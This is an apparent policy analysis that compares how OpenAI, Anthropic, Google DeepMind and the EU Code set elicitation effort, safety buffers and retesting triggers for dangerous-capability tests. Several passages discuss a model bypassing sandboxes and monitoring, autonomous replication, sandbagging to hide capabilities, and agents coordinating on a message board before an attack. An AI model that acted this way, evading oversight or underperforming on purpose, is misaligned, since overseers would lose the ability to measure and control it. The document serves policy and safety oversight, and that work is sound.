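Companies and regulators largely agree that testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, but few of their rules specify the size of the safety buffer. Most of the detail is in AI companies' own frameworks, which describe the dangers each company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation and a schedule of tests among the elements these frameworks share.

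The frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice and supplying a framework to the AI Office. The Code's Safety and Security chapter dates from July 2025.

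OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The older framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer one includes any incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Despite this lower bar for severe harm, the capability thresholds for hacking and biology are almost the same in both.

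The table compares these two with the first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU Code.

| | Attacker assumed | Elicitation and access | Safety buffer | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The adversary in each threat model | Rises with the access OpenAI expects to give | Allows for uncertainty, with no number | A new leading model, an unexpected jump in ability, or a major change in access |
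| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Malicious users, and a model that evades control | No specific rule | "Appropriate safety margins" | Signs that the risk has changed, plus a review every six months |
| Anthropic, versions 1 and 2 | Users with jailbreaks, and thieves | Assumed theft was possible for every model | At first, 6× effective compute | 4× effective compute, or a fixed number of months |
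| Google DeepMind | Malicious users, thieves, and a misaligned model | Adds the tools that people are likely to use with the model | An alert threshold below the dangerous level | At first, 6× effective compute or three months of fine-tuning; later, no fixed interval |
| EU Code | The misuse actors relevant to each risk | Must match the expected use | An "appropriate" margin | Trigger points the developer chooses, plus a report every six months |

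### Which attacker the rules assume

OpenAI's rule for misuse is that its tests should approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding available at the time. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve.

The threshold itself also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI places a model at the High level in biology if it gives a novice with a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. The Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Testing for the High level still needs expert elicitation, because a novice can download a scaffold or copy a jailbreak made by someone more skilled.

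The EU Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, so a developer that falls short can't compensate just by claiming a larger buffer. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model.

Anthropic has a concrete way to check whether its testers are good enough, but only for attacks on safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders for successful jailbreaks, and hundreds of people had taken part. Anthropic worried that it might one day face more sophisticated attackers than it could simulate this way, including state-sponsored teams.

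Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties on its biological-weapons filters that had run from April to September. Matching hundreds of outsiders is a much clearer standard than "adequate red-teaming". But Anthropic did the comparison itself. Finding jailbreaks in a filter is also a different skill from retraining a stolen model, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic could match a state that held the weights.

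The rules are weakest where the model itself is the adversary. In April 2025, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in hacking. But it left autonomous replication, the ability to survive and spread without human help, in a category for further research, with no threshold that would trigger precautions. OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers for loss of control, which the company calls exploratory except for the parts about self-improvement.

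OpenAI proposes addressing sandbagging with either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it tried. The bound is hard to set because testers don't know how much the model is hiding.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further in setting out an argument. The first claim in its chapter on misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Without a claim of this kind, a buffer means little in a safety case for escape. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

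### Whether elicitation rises with access

Under OpenAI's framework, testers should adjust their elicitation methods to the access OpenAI expects people to have. For example, they should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, and OpenAI did this fine-tuning for gpt-oss. OpenAI may also need to reassess an existing model after a major change in access, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

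The word "expected" weakens this rule. OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to steal a closed model, so the rule doesn't clearly require testers to fine-tune one as a thief would. OpenAI relies on security against theft instead, and requires stronger security once a model reaches the High level. But the test for that level may not include anything a thief could do beyond removing refusals and adding good scaffolding.

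In the worked example, the same model passed on a monitored service and failed as a stolen copy. A developer that tested only the access it expected users to have might give the model ordinary security, even though a thief could raise its capabilities well above the threshold. The developer could avoid this by using one score to decide how to release the model and another to decide how well to guard it. The second score would come from a fine-tuned version and include a larger safety buffer.

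Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to this. In its second version, from October 2024, Anthropic told testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without their safety training. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. These assumptions applied to every model the policy covered, whether or not Anthropic meant to publish the weights. Anthropic still didn't specify how many years of later improvement the test should allow for.

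The EU Code has a similar gap to OpenAI's framework. Its elicitation rule requires testers to match the expected use context, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding. The Code deals with theft mainly through a separate security goal, which must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer could read the Code's phrase "relevant misuse actors" to include thieves, and would then have to match their ability to fine-tune. The Code would be clearer if it required this reading.

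The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats theft separately in AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse of powerful models. The second draft, which NIST published for comment in January 2025, has one objective for managing the risk of theft and others for measuring misuse and responding to it after release. This division is useful because a developer has to think about theft before it builds the model. But it again treats theft mostly as a security matter, although the developer also needs a capability test to know how much security the model needs.

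### How the buffer is defined

The clearest fixed buffer was in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023. Anthropic planned to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and set its warning signs to appear while the model was still at least a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning signs in one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next. Reaching the dangerous level would still take 1.5 times as much again (6 ÷ 4), which gave Anthropic some room to finish the tests and respond.

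This sixfold buffer was precise and easy to check, and it could be reasonable for the case it was designed for, a developer that keeps training its own model. It would be far too small for theft. According to the research that AISI cites, better elicitation improves a model about as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, so a skilled thief might use up the whole buffer with existing methods.

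Google DeepMind builds its buffer into an alert threshold, a test result that indicates the model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Under its February 2025 framework, it could lower the threshold or test more often if progress became too fast for the existing buffer. This makes the buffer depend on the growth rate, as it should. But the framework didn't specify a growth rate or buffer size, so an outsider couldn't tell when Google DeepMind ought to make either change.

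The EU Code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and the chance that safeguards fail or that somebody gets around them. The first two correspond to the elicitation gap and growth terms in the formula for adjusting a test score. Developers choose the size of the margin, but it must be appropriate for the risk.

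OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later do. In its newer framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI applied this principle to Astra in August 2026.

An advantage of the "cannot rule out" rule is that the safety buffer grows with the uncertainty. A developer with a crude test can rule out very little, so it has to take precautions early, which gives it a reason to build a better test. METR's use of confidence intervals works the same way. But OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be to rule something out, and a company that needs to be 80% sure will clear many more models than one that needs to be 99% sure.

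The rule also concerns whether the model has already reached the threshold, so it can cover what the testers missed but not what people invent later, unless the developer adds a forecast. OpenAI partly addresses this by recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. That record would be especially useful for theft if it gave a date or a growth rate, because the developer can't respond to changed conditions once the model has been stolen.

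Neither of OpenAI's frameworks explicitly allows a smaller buffer on the grounds that OpenAI can ban users or withdraw a model. The older one treats monitoring as a safeguard and requires OpenAI to show that it can stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. This keeps the capability test separate from the decision on whether the safeguards are good enough for release. This makes sense because OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm is immediate or can't be undone, so a late correction would be of little use.

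### What triggers a new test

Fixed testing intervals have mostly become longer or disappeared. In 2023, Anthropic required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. The second version of its policy extended the three months to six, partly because the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the next version left out both numbers.

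Anthropic's reason for the longer interval has some merit. If a good round of elicitation takes two months, a company that starts one every three months will spend two-thirds of its time testing and may start to test less carefully. A company can instead run cheap tests often and a thorough one less often. OpenAI does this with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It then checks the result with more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming.

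OpenAI runs new tests mainly when certain events occur. It tests every leading model it plans to release, any internal agent substantially more capable than earlier ones, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. It doesn't ordinarily require more precautions for fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that was below the High level, unless it has reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. This exemption avoids a lot of repeated work, but it relies on someone noticing such an increase.

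Events at the company also reveal little about new elicitation techniques developed elsewhere. OpenAI watches for these techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, with no deadline. The newer framework adds a deadline, with OpenAI deciding every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

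A six-month interval is tolerable for a monitored service. Suppose the developer in the worked example runs a new test every six months and needs two weeks to respond. If methods improve by 1.5× a year, the highest measured score that would pass is about 6.6 hours, compared with 7.3 hours for quarterly testing. At 3× a year, it is about 4.5 hours instead of 6. The 4-hour model passes in every case. But a developer can rely on these figures only if it repeats the test, and deciding whether to update a report might involve much less. The developer can't know that a model's abilities "haven't materially changed" without trying the new methods on it.

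The EU Code lets developers choose trigger points for lighter tests and suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer, or the tools a model can use. The last three matter most for misuse, because each can increase what users get from a model whose weights haven't changed. A developer that raises its customers' token limit tenfold, for example, should repeat its hacking tests even if it has done no further training.

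OpenAI has also begun to use one model's capability as the trigger for precautions on others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that running the covered models with this monitoring takes about 20% more compute. Comparing two models is much simpler than forecasting danger. But OpenAI introduced the trigger in response to an incident that partly involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so it came too late for the first model at that level.

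### Revising the rules as models approach them

The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level in hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra might already have reached it, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one.

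OpenAI still judged Astra under the old framework. It paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and continued smaller work under stricter controls before it cleared the model for release. News searches found no published replacement for the framework by the end of November.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company imposed costly delays and wrote new security requirements as it went, which is close to what the framework required. But some development continued while it was still deciding what the Critical level required. If a company can specify the standard after reaching the threshold, the rule gives it little protection from commercial pressure when that pressure is greatest.

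Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's earlier policies required safeguards for each capability level, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

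Version 3 relies more on published plans and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic said the change would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, includes rules for external review of the reports. Anthropic says that, under a change from April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

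A Risk Report can include separate arguments for a stolen copy, a public service and a misaligned model, while a single testing interval can't distinguish between them. The report's quality depends on who checks it. Before the August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes, but changing thresholds makes it harder to compare safety buffers from one report to the next.

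### What outside assessments found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study from December 2025, is the most detailed comparison. SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their competitors' practices.

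SaferAI checked for evidence that a company's elicitation methods match the effort likely attackers would make and that the company accounts for later post-training enhancements. One company scored 25% on the second criterion. SaferAI also wants thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, was 17%. Even the best practices combined reached only 39%, and companies can't close the remaining gap by copying each other because nobody has written down a good method.

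*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A safety buffer has to keep the probability of harm below some level, so a company that hasn't chosen that level can't show that its buffer is large enough. The paper also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions.

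The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may test more carefully than its framework describes or ignore the framework. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and the subjective judgment involved in scoring. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's newer framework, so its scores don't describe the current documents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares companies' safety practices, including elicitation, in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, it found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The biggest difference between companies at that time was whether they published such tests at all, and the quality of elicitation mattered only for those that did.

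### Fixed numbers or case-by-case judgment

A fixed numerical buffer is easy to check. If a company has promised to act at half the threshold, an outsider who knows the test score can see whether it did. But a company that promised an "appropriate" margin can look at the score first and then decide that the margin was large enough. SaferAI similarly points out that once a company has stated its risk tolerance explicitly, everyone can see if the company later weakens that limit.

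The law currently gives companies a reason to avoid numerical commitments. If California can fine a company for violating its own framework, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A company that volunteers a 4× buffer faces more of that risk than a competitor that promises "appropriate safety margins", even if the first company is more careful. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to commit to numbers.

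Competition creates a similar problem. OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but several companies measure risk against their competitors, and SaferAI warns that this could lower standards everywhere. A shared numerical minimum would prevent this more reliably than a promise to stay slightly more protective than the least protective developer.

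The main argument for leaving the buffer to judgment is that nobody knows the right number. The worked example needed a total buffer of about 2.2× for a monitored service and 10× for a stolen copy, and the second figure varied greatly with the assumed growth rate. A single legal buffer of 2× would give false reassurance about theft, while one of 10× would force expensive precautions on many low-risk services. A published limit would also let a sandbagging model, or a company under pressure, aim to stay just below it.

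Any numerical limit also needs a unit of measurement. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

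Perplexity would therefore be a poor basis for a safety buffer. It could help regulators track improvements in the underlying models, but it doesn't reflect many of the post-training enhancements that the buffer is supposed to cover. A user with good tools, or a thief with a training budget, could get much more out of one model than out of another with the same perplexity.

Relying on judgment has had mixed results. It worked fairly well when OpenAI tightened security around Astra before having proof that the model was over the threshold. It failed in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff let a run continue despite the alert about the agents' message board. A rule requiring staff to pause such a run until they had ruled out a breach might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

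The best compromise is to require each developer to publish, before it runs the tests, the elicitation gap, look-ahead period, growth rate and measurement error it assumes for each threat, along with its evidence. The developer would also have to explain any later change. Regulators would not need to know the right values, but they could set cautious defaults for a developer that can't justify its own, such as three years of growth for a stolen model. A year later, reviewers could test the same model with the latest methods and check whether the buffer had been large enough.

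OpenAI already chooses the warning scores for its automated tests in advance, which is part of what this would take. METR asked OpenAI for clearer criteria during the gpt-oss review, and OpenAI kept its biology and chemistry thresholds private. It may have a good reason to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test, but it could share them confidentially with a regulator or an outside reviewer, and publish the size of the buffer without the test questions.
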